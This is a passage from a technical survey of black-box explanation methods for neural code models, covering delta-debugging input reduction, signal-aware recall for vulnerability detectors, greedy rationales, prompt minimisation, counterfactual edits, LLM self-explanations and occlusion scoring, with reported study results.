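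A 1-minimal input can also contain unnecessary parts if they can only be removed together. For example, a parser rejects code with one bracket of a pair missing but may accept it with both gone. This couldn't happen if the output were monotone, meaning that adding parts to an input that keeps the output never changes the output. If a smaller subset of a 1-minimal input kept the output, adding back all but one of the removed parts would keep it too, but removing any single part from a 1-minimal input changes the output by definition.

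Code models aren't monotone in this sense. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a vulnerability detector with an F1 of 99%. The detector correctly flagged a short program that wrote beyond the end of an array. Adding the statement `a = 43;` after the write made the detector judge the program benign, although the faulty write was still there.

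The result also depends on which property the reduced input must preserve. Zeller and Hildebrandt found that a reduced input could crash a program for a different reason from the original, so they repeated some experiments, requiring the crash to happen at the same place in the code. This stricter condition produced larger reduced inputs for three of the six programs they tested. Similarly, a function that a detector flags as vulnerable because of an overflow may shrink to one that it flags for something else. An explainer with access to the model's scores can also require the probability to stay high, but the reason may still differ.

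### Four models that needed little of their input

*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) applied ddmin to four code models with a tool called SIVAND. Two, code2vec and code2seq, predicted the names of Java methods. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, were used to detect variable misuse in Python, where a programmer has written one variable in place of another. Their task was to identify both the wrong variable and the correct one.

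In one example, code2vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. The body calls `super.onCreate`, which runs the parent class's version of the method, and then `setContentView`, which Android programs use to set up the screen. A programmer could recognise the method from either call. SIVAND, deleting single characters, reduced it to

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

where the first `onCreate` is the method's own name, which the model has to predict. The probability of the right name was still 0.99 after `super` had shrunk to `s`. It later fell to 0.46, rose to 0.86 as more characters disappeared, and ended at 0.79. Rabin and colleagues conclude that code2vec may have noticed the Android clues but didn't need them. A call to something named `onCreate` was enough. The reduced method parses, which code2vec requires, but it wouldn't compile, and a network trained on real methods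 has probably never seen anything like it.

On average, SIVAND removed 62% of the tokens it was allowed to remove for code2vec and 61% for code2seq, the two method-naming models. For the variable-misuse models, it removed 94% for the recurrent network and 89% for the transformer. Different removal rules partly explain the gap between the tasks. The method-naming models need input that parses, so some syntax always has to stay. The variable-misuse models accept any sequence of tokens, but SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of a variable because each one was a possible answer. The recurrent network therefore needed almost nothing except the variables. SIVAND never tried to remove any variables, so it is unknown whether the network needed all of them.

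The reduced programs also showed differences between models that made the same prediction. One Python function passed the variable `mtime` to a call that should have received `name`. The recurrent network's reduced program kept mainly that call. The transformer's kept a later line that assigns a value to `mtime`, which looks odd because the variable has already been used. Either could be the start of a sensible explanation. Rabin and colleagues relate the difference to architecture, because recurrent networks rely more on nearby tokens and transformers can draw on the whole function.

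They also reduced programs that the models got wrong, keeping the wrong prediction unchanged. Averaged over all four models, programs shrank by 62.9% when the prediction was correct and by 64.8% when it was wrong, so a short reduced program doesn't indicate that the prediction is right.

Rabin and colleagues compared the tokens in each reduced program with an equal number of high-attention tokens and counted how many appeared in both. The average overlap was 64% for code2vec, 73% for code2seq and 86% for the transformer on programs with a bug. Some overlap would occur by chance, because if a reduced program keeps 40% of the tokens, a random selection of the same size would include about 40% of those kept. Rabin and colleagues describe the overlap as large in their results, but elsewhere they write that code2vec's attention correlates poorly with the essential tokens. The comparison gives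 modest support for using attention as a rough guide, but it does not support using attention to decide which tokens a prediction required.

Rabin and colleagues call the surviving patterns shortcuts, but they don't dismiss the models for using them, because a network that predicts hundreds of thousands of method names needs a very large number of these patterns, and learning them is hard. They suggest that training one model on many tasks might make it use more of its input. They also acknowledge that deletion works best when a prediction depends on a few separate tokens. If a model relied on a function's length, SIVAND would either stop early or leave an uninterpretable fragment.

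### Reduction that follows the grammar

Because SIVAND deletes tokens without regard to syntax, only about one in ten of its candidate programs for the method-naming models parsed. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaced ddmin with Perses, a reducer that works on the program's syntax tree. Perses deletes a node and everything beneath it only if the grammar allows it, so every candidate is syntactically valid. Since one deletion can make another possible, Perses goes over the tree repeatedly until no node can be deleted without breaking the grammar or changing the output. The result is "1-tree-minimal", the tree counterpart of 1-minimal.

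The combined tool, SIVAND-Perses, removed 20% more tokens than ddmin on average, in 70% fewer steps and about half the time. It removed about 30% more for methods of around 100 lines, but only 5% more for methods with rare names. The tests covered only method naming, with code2vec and code2seq.

Different reducers also produced different explanations of the same prediction. For a method that code2seq correctly named `main`, deleting characters left an identifier `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting tree nodes left the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because several explanations reveal more than a single one does. It also means that each reduced program depends on the unit deleted as well as on the model.

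To find patterns across predictions, the researchers collected the reduced programs for each of ten common method names and listed the tokens that appeared in at least half of them. For `equals`, the lists included `boolean`, `Object` and `obj`. For `init`, the only such token with code2seq was `void`. This result is not very informative, because a valid Java method needs a return type, so a grammar-guided reducer can't delete it.

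Rabin and colleagues also tested whether the listed tokens mattered in complete programs. They took methods that code2seq had named correctly and renamed variables to `var`, one at a time. Across all variables, renaming changed the prediction in 14% of cases, compared with 38% for variables on the SIVAND-Perses list. The figures for code2vec were 11% and 18%. This is better evidence that the listed tokens matter than the reductions alone, because the renamed programs are complete and keep their meaning.

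### Does a detector need the flaw?

Vulnerability detection allows a sharper test, because the dataset records where the flaw is. If a detector still flags a program after the flaw is gone, the flaw wasn't necessary for that prediction. Suneja and colleagues built a test on this idea at about the same time as SIVAND. They used ddmin to reduce functions that a detector had correctly flagged, keeping the prediction "vulnerable", and then used Infer, a conventional program analyser, to check whether the original flaw was still there. Where Infer's result differed from the recorded flaw, they compared line numbers instead.

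In one example, a program copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. A convolutional network with an F1 of 97% flagged it. The reduced program keeps the buffer, the source text and an empty loop, but not the statement that copies the characters. The network flagged this harmless program too.

Suneja and colleagues turned the test into a measure called signal-aware recall. Let TP be the number of vulnerable functions that a detector flags, FN the number it misses, and TP′ the number of flagged functions whose reduced version still contains the original flaw. Then

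$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{signal-aware recall} = \frac{TP'}{TP + FN}$$

They compared three kinds of network on two synthetic datasets and one from real GitHub projects. Each cell in the table below gives recall followed by signal-aware recall, in per cent.

| Dataset | Convolutional | Recurrent | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic buffer overflows) | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
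| Juliet (synthetic, several kinds of flaw) | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
| GitHub projects | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

On the synthetic data, the sets of functions on which the three networks passed the test overlapped by more than 90%. Networks with such different designs are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so they had probably learned the same quirks of the datasets.

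The smaller drop on GitHub code is harder to interpret. About 85% of the correctly flagged functions kept their flaw, but the reduced functions also kept more than half of their tokens on average. Some flaws may have survived only because so much of the code remained.

So much remained partly because Suneja and colleagues required every reduced program to compile, in fairness to models trained on valid code. This requirement can distort an explanation. In the two-call example, `gets(buf)` doesn't compile without the declaration of `buf` in S1. ddmin would therefore stop at S1 and S2, and S1 would look like part of the reason for the detector's verdict even though it doesn't affect it. For the convolutional network on Juliet, 14% of the correctly flagged functions couldn't be reduced at all, mostly because they used Windows headers that didn't compile on the researchers' Linux machines.

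Suneja and colleagues describe signal-aware recall as an upper bound, because a smaller program that ddmin missed might lack the flaw. But the measure can also underestimate a detector's ability to recognise the flaw. Suppose a detector reacts to both the real flaw and a misleading variable name, and either is enough. If ddmin keeps the name and removes the flaw, signal-aware recall doesn't count the detection, even though the detector would have recognised the flaw. The measure is best read as showing how often a detector can produce the same output without the flaw, and a low value doesn't prove that the detector can't recognise it.

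These networks were small and are now old, but the result fits Cichoń and Dmitruk's finding that much newer language models often flag both a vulnerable function and its fixed version.

### Building up from nothing

The search can also start from an empty input and add parts until the output appears. Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, developed this approach for models that generate text, where each new token needs its own explanation. They call the result a rationale. Let S be the set of tokens chosen so far, x_S the input with only those tokens, and y the token that the model generated from the full input. At each step, their greedy algorithm adds the token

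$$k^* = \arg\max_{k \notin S} P(y \mid x_{S \cup \{k\}})$$

which is the one that raises the probability of y the most. It stops when y becomes the model's most likely next token.

The method needs access to the model's probability scores, because most single additions to an empty input leave the model's top choice unchanged and so can't guide the search. In the two-call example, adding `gets` or `strcpy` raises the score from 0 to 1, so the algorithm picks one of them and stops, just as ddmin does. If a detector gave a score of 1 only when two statements were both present and 0 otherwise, no first step would raise the score, and the first choice would be arbitrary. The algorithm also never removes a token it has added, so a token that later additions make redundant stays in the rationale.

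In practice, the greedy choice worked well. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, short passages in which the last word depended on an earlier one. For example, a passage might mention Japan, include an unrelated sentence about a nightmare, and end with the name of the capital. On 40 examples small enough for an exhaustive search, the greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones.

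For comparison, they built rationales from gradient and attention scores by adding tokens from the highest score down until GPT-2 gave the same word:

| Method | Average length in tokens | Length relative to the shortest | Rationales free of the unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% |
| Attention, all layers averaged | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% |
| Gradient length (saliency) | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% |
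| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 0% |

The greedy method's rationales are shorter, as expected, because only that method is designed to find a short sufficient set. The last column is more informative because the greedy algorithm wasn't designed to avoid the unrelated sentence. Even so, more than half of its rationales included part of that sentence. The attribution methods were better at picking the first few tokens. On a set of stories in which people had marked the informative words, the first five tokens from averaged attention matched the human choices better than the first five greedy ones. A high score therefore seems to be a reasonable sign that a token matters, but taking the top-scoring tokens is a poor way to find a set sufficient to keep the output.

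A model trained on complete text may behave strangely when most of its input is missing. When GPT-2 saw only the word "the" at a position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. Vafa and colleagues corrected this by training the model further on inputs with random words left out, a technique called word dropout. They describe greedy rationalisation as black-box, and the search needs only probabilities, but this extra training requires changing the model's weights. The rationales therefore explain the retrained model, which predicted held-out text as well as the original did. That makes it a plausible substitute but doesn't establish that both models rely on the same words.

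In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2025) applied the same algorithm and the same kind of retraining to code. Their framework, CodeQ, finds a rationale for each generated token and sorts the rationale's tokens into categories such as conditionals, loops, indentation and punctuation. They studied a 110-million-parameter model that completes Python code and a 400-million-parameter model that writes tests for Java methods. They combined rationales from thousands of outputs to look for patterns that no single explanation would reveal.

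The Python model relied on indentation and punctuation far more often than on conditional logic, and when it generated loops, the tokens that mattered most were usually from loops already in the prompt. The rationales also shared few tokens with the explanations of 37 human participants. Agreement was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation (0 means no shared tokens and 1 means identical sets). This makes the rationales less plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are unfaithful. Khati and colleagues argue that the rationales are faithful by design because each is a minimal set that preserves the prediction, but the greedy algorithm guarantees only that the set is sufficient for the retrained model, not that it is minimal.

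### Prompts and unstable outputs

The condition that the output stay the same is harder to apply to large language models. A detector returns a label, but a language model may return a page of text, and two runs on the same prompt can differ in wording without differing in meaning. An explainer therefore needs rules for which differences count and what to do when an output doesn't repeat.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, dealt with both problems in a tool called DD-FSM, which applies ddmin to few-shot prompts, meaning prompts that include worked examples. Their prompt shows a model how to break a programming request into numbered constraints, such as "takes a list of numbers as input", and combine them in a logical formula. Two requests with different wording can then be compared through their formulas. Each shortened prompt has to work on two new inquiries,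 and its result falls into one of three classes:

- "preserved" if the formulas for both inquiries match those from the full prompt, and match again when the model repeats the task;
- "lost" if the model no longer produces the required formulas;
- "unresolved" if it produces formulas that differ from the originals, or that match the first time and not the second.

ddmin accepts a shorter prompt only if the result is "preserved". The other two classes lead to the same decision, so the distinction between them helps researchers understand the failures but doesn't change the search. The repeated run makes it less likely that ddmin accepts a prompt that worked by luck. It can't rule this out, since a prompt that works 70% of the time will pass two independent runs about half the time, and ddmin tries many prompts.

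Alfageeh and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens). On average, ddmin removed 65.3% of the prompt's characters, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The figure ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. ddmin removed most of the notes on how one request related to the previous one, but kept the labels for requests and constraints more often. The models seem to have used the examples mainly as a template for the format.

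Larger models generally needed less of the prompt, but size wasn't the only factor. Prompts for Gemma-2-9B could be cut by 68% on average and those for Llama-3.1-8B by only 52%, although the two models are almost the same size. These results also don't settle whether broader training makes a model use more of its input, as Rabin and colleagues had hoped. A large model may need few examples because it can already do the task well, which is different from judging a program without using most of it.

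Alfageeh and colleagues ran each shortened prompt ten more times on the model it came from. Four of the six models reproduced the original constraints every time at temperature 0, and three did so at 0.5. They also tried each prompt on the other five models. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78%. Llama-3.3-70B's prompt, the shortest at about 29 tokens, transferred poorly, while Gemma's prompt of about 90 tokens worked on all five other models with an average accuracy of 97%. A prompt shortened for one model may therefore leave out text that another model needs.

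These results come from a single few-shot prompt and two inquiries about programming tasks. The percentages depend as much on how much spare material that prompt contained as on the models, and a terse prompt might hardly shrink at all. Alfageeh and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is narrow and that the results may not hold for proprietary frontier models. They also call the surviving parts "causally necessary", which is true only within the shortened prompt. If two examples in the full prompt show the same format, ddmin can remove either one, and the other then becomes necessary.

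*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ddmin to shorten another kind of prompt, the descriptions that coding agents read when choosing among skills. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. ddmin tries removing clauses that each express one idea, such as support for a particular login method. The test is whether a language model still picks the right skill for a set of requests when it also sees four similar skills and a decoy. Another model writes the decoy to be easily confused with the original.

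This simulated test is quick but can be too lenient, so Gao and colleagues also install the shortened description in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and check that the same requests still trigger the skill. If some don't, the tool restores up to three of the most helpful deleted clauses, and if that fails, it returns to the original description. Across 600 skills, descriptions shrank by 48% on average. A separate method that sorts text by type shortened the skills' main instructions by 39%, and the agents' results improved by 2.8%.

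Gao and colleagues wanted to save tokens rather than explain the agent's choices, but each shortened description also works as an explanation. The ddmin algorithm keeps only the clauses the model needed to tell the skill apart from its competitors. With different competitors, the model might need other clauses, so the explanation depends on the competitors as well as the skill.

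## Finding the smallest change that flips the output

Program reduction finds parts of the input that are enough to produce the output, but a developer who receives a warning usually wants to know what to change. In the two-call example, ddmin returned `gets` alone, but replacing `gets` leaves the warning in place. A counterfactual explanation is a small, realistic change to the input that changes the model's output, so it gives the developer at least one edit that would clear the warning.

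### Three conditions

Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, defined the idea for models that review code changes at Facebook. Let P be a program and π an edit, so that π(P) is the edited program. M is the model's output, G is the true answer (for example, whether the function really is vulnerable), and D is the distribution from which the model's training programs came. The edit is a counterfactual explanation if it meets three conditions:

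1. $M(P) \neq M(\pi(P))$: the model's output changes.
2. $G(P) \neq G(\pi(P))$: the true answer changes too.
3. $\pi(P) \sim D$: the edited program is natural, meaning that a programmer could plausibly have written it.

An adversarial example is also a small edit that changes the output, but it is meant to fool the model. The true answer stays the same, and the edited program needn't be natural. For example, adding `a = 43;` made Suneja and colleagues' detector pass a program even though it still contained a faulty write. The naturalness condition excludes a different kind of edit, such as replacing a function's return value with `await 5`. A model may drop its warning after such an edit only because it never learned to handle code like that.

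No explanation algorithm can enforce the condition on the true answer, because it would have to compute the true answer for every edited program. Anyone who had such an algorithm could use it in place of the model. Cito and colleagues rely on the model's accuracy instead. If a model is nearly always right about natural programs, a natural edit that changes its output will usually change the true answer as well.

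### Accurate on average, wrong about small edits

A counterfactual search explores small differences between programs, and a model can misjudge these even if it is right about most programs. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, tested detectors on such differences using real vulnerability fixes. Programmers wrote these fixes, so the changes are natural, and a fix that works changes the correct answer. A detector should therefore give the fixed version a lower probability of being vulnerable. Detectors built on four pretrained code models (CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5) did so for fewer than half of the pairs of vulnerable and fixed versions. When a fix made the function more than 15% longer, CodeBERT ranked only 25.8% of pairs correctly.

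Bian and colleagues attribute most of the problem to function length. In the training data, 0.27% of functions in the shortest of five length groups were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest, so a detector can score well by treating length as a sign of vulnerability. Fixes usually add checks, and 81.1% of the fixes in the training data made the function longer. When the researchers padded vulnerable functions with comments, the detectors' predicted probability of vulnerability rose, even though the code's behavior was unchanged.

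One pair comes from the ZIP reader of the SerenityOS operating system. CodeBERT labeled the fixed version vulnerable and the vulnerable version benign. Suppose a developer asks for a counterfactual explanation of the warning on the fixed version. Undoing the fix meets all three conditions, because the output changes from vulnerable to benign, the true answer changes from benign to vulnerable, and the result is code that a programmer wrote. The definition requires both answers to change, but not in the same direction, so a developer who followed this explanation would put the vulnerability back.

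Bian and colleagues then trained a detector on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions and reduced the influence of length on its output. It ranked 59.4% of pairs correctly, better than the other detectors they compared but not far above chance. *VISION* (2025) also trains detectors on counterfactual pairs, and displays attribution scores for both members of a pair so developers can see how the scores shift.

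The condition on the true answer can also exclude edits that someone would want to see. If a vulnerability detector reacts to the variable name `buf`, renaming the variable clears the warning but leaves the function just as vulnerable, so the edit counts as an adversarial example under the definition. In a similar example from Cito and colleagues, a model flagged a code change that might spread untrusted data, and the counterfactual showed that the model had relied on the variable name `content`, which doesn't affect where the data goes. Their algorithm can return such edits because it can't check the true answer. This helps someone debugging the model, but a developer trying to repair the code needs edits that meet the stricter definition.

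Cito and colleagues also use unreasonable counterfactuals to detect false alarms. Suppose a model predicts that a code change will slow a program down, and the only edit that flips the prediction changes a call that displays a button. A reviewer can see that the call doesn't affect speed, so the true answer is the same for both versions. Because there are only two possible answers and the model gave a different one for each version, it must be wrong about exactly one version. Cito and colleagues conclude that the original prediction was wrong, but the error could equally be in the prediction for the edited version. In the `a = 43;` example, the detector was right about the original program and wrong about the edited one. An unreasonable counterfactual is therefore a reason to examine a warning more closely, but not enough reason to dismiss it.

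### Letting a language model propose the edits

Cito and colleagues keep edits natural by using a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden tokens from the code on both sides. In their main example, a code change replaces `genStoreHandle`, an optimised call, with the more general `genHandle`, and adds several other lines. The model under study predicts a slowdown. If the explainer hides `genHandle`, the masked language model can fill the gap with `genSimple`, and the model under study then no longer predicts a slowdown. The developer learns that `genHandle` is the likely cause and can ignore the other lines for now.

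The search tries single tokens before larger sets:

1. Hide one token, ask the masked language model for plausible replacements, and query the model under study on each edited program. Do this for every token.
2. If a replacement changes the output, save it as an explanation. Don't extend it, because smaller explanations are preferable.
3. If no replacement for a token changes the output, keep that token as a candidate.
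4. Take the most promising candidate and add one more token. Hide all the tokens in the set together and repeat the test, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The method never reads weights or gradients, but it needs access to the model's score as well as its label. It can also return edits in several separate places. In another of the paper's examples, the prediction changes only when the edit replaces two calls that are separated by other code.

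Cito and colleagues settled on further rules after showing three Facebook engineers about ten predictions each. One rule, consistency, requires the algorithm to change every occurrence of an identifier together, because renaming a class where the program imports it but nowhere else makes no sense. One small explanation can therefore touch many lines. Under this rule, renaming a variable throughout a program also counts as a natural edit. Such an edit usually leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so consistency does not ensure that the true answer changes.

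The algorithm also prefers changes that are close together when it has several explanations to choose from, because the engineers found explanations confusing when one change was at the top of the code and another far below. This makes explanations easier to read but doesn't show whether the model relied on nearby tokens. Cito and colleagues considered allowing edits only in newly added lines, which the developer can most easily change. They decided against it because the models also used the deleted lines and the surrounding code.

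### Two calls, two replacements

Both calls in the two-call example have safer counterparts that take a length limit. Using them lowers a + b, the number of dangerous calls that the detector counts:

| Edit | a + b | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | vulnerable |
| Limit `gets` only | 1 | 1 | vulnerable |
| Limit `strcpy` only | 1 | 1 | vulnerable |
| Limit both | 0 | 0 | benign |

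Neither replacement is enough alone, so the smallest counterfactual explanation has to include both:

```c
char buf[8];                   // S1
fgets(buf, 8, stdin);          // S2
log(buf);                      // S3
strlcpy(dst, buf, dst_size);   // S4
```

Here `dst_size` is the number of bytes that `dst` can hold. The correct answer changes along with the verdict, because now neither call can write past the end of its buffer.

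ddmin returned only one call for the same verdict, and the two answers fit the relation that Ignatiev and colleagues proved. The minimal sets that keep the output are {`gets`} and {`strcpy`}, and a set of changes that flips it must share a member with each of them. Counterfactuals aren't always the larger of the two, though. If a detector flagged a function only when both calls were present, ddmin would return both and a counterfactual would need to replace only one.

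In this example, every single-token edit leaves the score at 1, so the algorithm can't use the scores to choose which edit to extend first. It might extend the edit to `log` before the edit to `gets`, and eventually return an edit that changes `log`, `gets` and `strcpy`. An explainer can remove unnecessary changes, such as the one to `log`, by undoing each change in turn and checking whether the verdict stays benign.

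The other difficulty is that the algorithm replaces tokens one for one. `fgets` needs two more arguments than `gets`, which the algorithm cannot add. It might propose `puts` instead, since `puts(buf)` is valid C. The toy detector would no longer count `gets`, but the program would now print a buffer that nothing has filled. Such an edit correctly shows which token the detector reacted to, but it would be a bad repair.

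### The study at Facebook

Cito and colleagues tried the method on three models that Facebook used to review code changes. One predicted slowdowns, another predicted whether the developer's test plan should include a screenshot, and the third looked for paths by which untrusted data could spread. All three were transformers pretrained on millions of Facebook code changes and then trained further for their separate tasks.

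Three engineers and research scientists examined explanations for 30 predictions. They rated 25 of the explanations useful, including nine very useful, and correctly judged whether the prediction was a true or false alarm in 26 cases. They complained mainly about irrational edits, such as a call to a method that didn't exist in the class. The masked language model's proposals therefore weren't always as natural as the definition requires.

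For true alarms, the explanation usually pointed to code the participants already suspected, and one participant warned that this could encourage confirmation bias. The best clue that an alarm was false was an explanation that concerned irrelevant code or proposed a senseless change.

These results are encouraging, but the study was very small. Only three people made the 30 judgements, of which 26 were correct. Even if the judgements were independent, the true rate of correct judgements could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Cito and colleagues report no comparison with judgements made without explanations, so it isn't clear how much the explanations helped. They report 85% correct judgements for the slowdown model and 90% for the test-plan model, but no figure for the untrusted-data model.

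They used that last model to compare against SEDC, a method David Martens and Foster Provost published in 2014 for document classifiers. SEDC searches greedily, removing combinations of tokens without replacing them until the output flips. Domain experts had already written their reasons for labelling the code changes. An explanation counted as a match if it shared at least half of its tokens with those reasons. If both methods produced a match, the shorter explanation won.

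The replacement method beat SEDC in nine of eleven cases, tied in one and lost in one. SEDC found no explanation in four cases. In the seven cases where both methods found an explanation, replacement won five, tied one and lost one, so its advantage doesn't come only from SEDC's failures.

The choice of cases matters more. Cito and colleagues started with 30 code changes and dropped those for which they couldn't find a counterfactual of at most five tokens, which left 11. Their method therefore explains every remaining case, but a developer would have received no short explanation for nearly two thirds of the original sample. Two of the researchers also judged the matches themselves. Above all, a match with an expert's reasons measures plausibility, so although both methods return edits that flip the output, the comparison can't show which edits better reflect what the model relied on.

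The study by Cito and colleagues has no gradient baseline. They tried integrated gradients early on but got no useful explanations, which they attribute to the lack of meaningful inputs between an empty token and a real one. They report neither figures nor their settings, which can determine how well a gradient method works. A fair test would also have to turn the gradient scores into edits, for example by replacing the highest-scoring tokens until the output flips. The study is therefore good evidence that replacing tokens produces more convincing explanations than removing them, but it doesn't show how either approach compares with gradients.

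### Searches built for vulnerability detectors

*Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for a small number of tokens that contribute strongly to a vulnerability detector's prediction. The paper reports higher fidelity than existing methods, especially when the features depend on one another. In the two-call example, a method that tests one token at a time would miss both calls. The search identifies important tokens but doesn't show the developer what to write instead.

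Some detectors take a graph of the program as input, with edges for syntax, execution order and data flow. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024), earlier explainers for vulnerability detectors typically picked out features that contribute to the prediction, such as part of this graph. The paper calls this factual reasoning and proposes a counterfactual explainer instead. Like program reduction, factual explainers show what supports a warning but not what would remove it.

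### When the output is a program

An explainer for a model that writes code first has to define what counts as a flipped output, since the text can vary from run to run. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adds a classifier that checks the generated text for a chosen property. The method treats the generator and the classifier as one system, replaces words or sentences of the prompt with underscores, and measures how the probability of the property changes.

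Their case studies cover political leaning, toxicity and sentiment, but the same setup could work for code, with a test suite or a vulnerability scanner as the classifier. Suppose a prompt leads a model to write code vulnerable to database attacks in eight runs out of ten. If hiding the phrase "keep it short" lowers the rate to one in ten, the phrase is a good candidate explanation. The result would depend on the scanner, since a change that only makes the flaw harder to detect would look like an improvement.

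In *Success is in the Details*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same kind of model responds to small prompt edits that should change the program, rather than searching for edits that do change it. Language models proposed variations on 215 easy programming problems, such as changing "add one" to "double". Experienced competition programmers then checked that each variation required a different program and wrote the new solution. Their checks guarantee that the correct program changes, which an algorithm can't do.

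On the resulting 186 problems, most models did markedly worse than on the originals, often by more than 15%. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the variations. The most common mistake was to solve the original problem instead, possibly because it or something similar had been in the training data. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The test is still useful for explaining a single output. If a model writes the same program after someone changes a crucial word in the prompt, that word probably had little influence on the program.

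### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A large language model can also propose the edit. The explainer prompts the model to classify the input, then prompts it to change the input so that the classification would be different. This takes two prompts instead of a long search, and the model can rewrite a whole expression where the token-by-token method could only swap one name for another. But the model may be wrong about how it would classify the edited input, so the explainer has to submit that input as a new query to check.

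Many proposals fail this check. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on six datasets, none of them about code. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 16 to a word problem and was then asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Across the seven models, only 0–13% of revised mathematics problems led to the requested answer.

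That test is stricter than asking for any change, since the revised problem did change the answer from 16. Yes-or-no tasks better show how often models fail to flip their own output. On a question about whether a person earned more than $50,000, success rates ranged from 6% to 100% among the six models that regularly produced an edit.

The new query should not include the earlier conversation, because it can make a failed explanation look like a good one. When the conversation stayed in the context, Mistral-Small-24B's success rate on mathematics rose from 0% to 86%, but the model may have just repeated the requested number, which the conversation contains.

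An edit may flip a model's output and still reveal little. For example, deleting a whole function may remove a vulnerability warning without showing what caused it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on prediction tasks with so few possible inputs that they could query each model on all of them. They could then compare the edit a model proposed with the smallest one that would flip its answer. When not told to keep its edits small, o3 always proposed edits that flipped its answer, but they were often extreme. When asked to make a house seem worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases.

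When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of proposals that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable answers can't explain most of these failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.

Later results show that model size helps, up to a point. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. It was lowest, at 3%, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and reached 82–96% for models with 70 billion or more. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between general ability and success,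 but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and their test required edits to be both effective and as small as possible.

Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. When they asked a model to name the important words before editing them, its edits usually agreed better with human annotations and stayed closer to the original text. But the edits didn't flip the answer any more reliably, so judging them by how sensible they looked would have favored the wrong prompt.

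None of these three studies used code or the strongest current models, so success rates for a present-day vulnerability detector could be much higher. But the check takes only one query, so there is little reason to skip it.

Delta debugging can also reduce an edit that flips the output but changes too much. It then removes individual changes instead of pieces of the program, while keeping the output flipped. Suppose a model clears the warning in the two-call example by limiting both calls, renaming `buf` and deleting the `log` statement. ddmin would undo the renaming and restore `log`, because the verdict stays benign without those changes, but it would keep the changes to both calls.

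## Scoring every part of the input by repeated queries

A search for the smallest input or the smallest edit may take hundreds of queries, but it returns a single altered program. Other black-box methods return a score for each part of the input, as gradient methods do. They query the model on many altered inputs and average the results, rather than stopping when one input meets a condition. Even an altered program that leaves the verdict unchanged therefore affects the scores.

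### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion removes or masks one part of the input and records how much the output changes:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here f is the model's output and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part i. An input with n parts takes n + 1 queries. If the model returns only a predicted label, f is that label, and most parts of a long function will score exactly 0 because removing any one of them doesn't change it. Access to the model's output scores gives finer results.

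In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) applied occlusion to language models that turn building regulations into Python scripts. Their f is the log-probability of the whole script. They removed one word of the regulation at a time, skipping common words such as "the". A word's score is positive if it made the script more likely and negative if less likely.

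They compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. Training updated all the weights in one version and only a small set of added weights in the other two. On 79 regulations, the scores of the two versions with added weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. Each had a similarity of only 0.29 with the fully updated version. An explanation of one version may therefore not hold for another, even when both learned the same task from the same kind of data.

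Removing one occurrence of a repeated word can hide the word's influence, because the other occurrences remain. One of the regulations, for example, contains the phrase "pumping capacity" three times. The phrase still stood out in the fully trained model's scores, but a low score for a repeated word wouldn't show that the word had no effect on a model's output.

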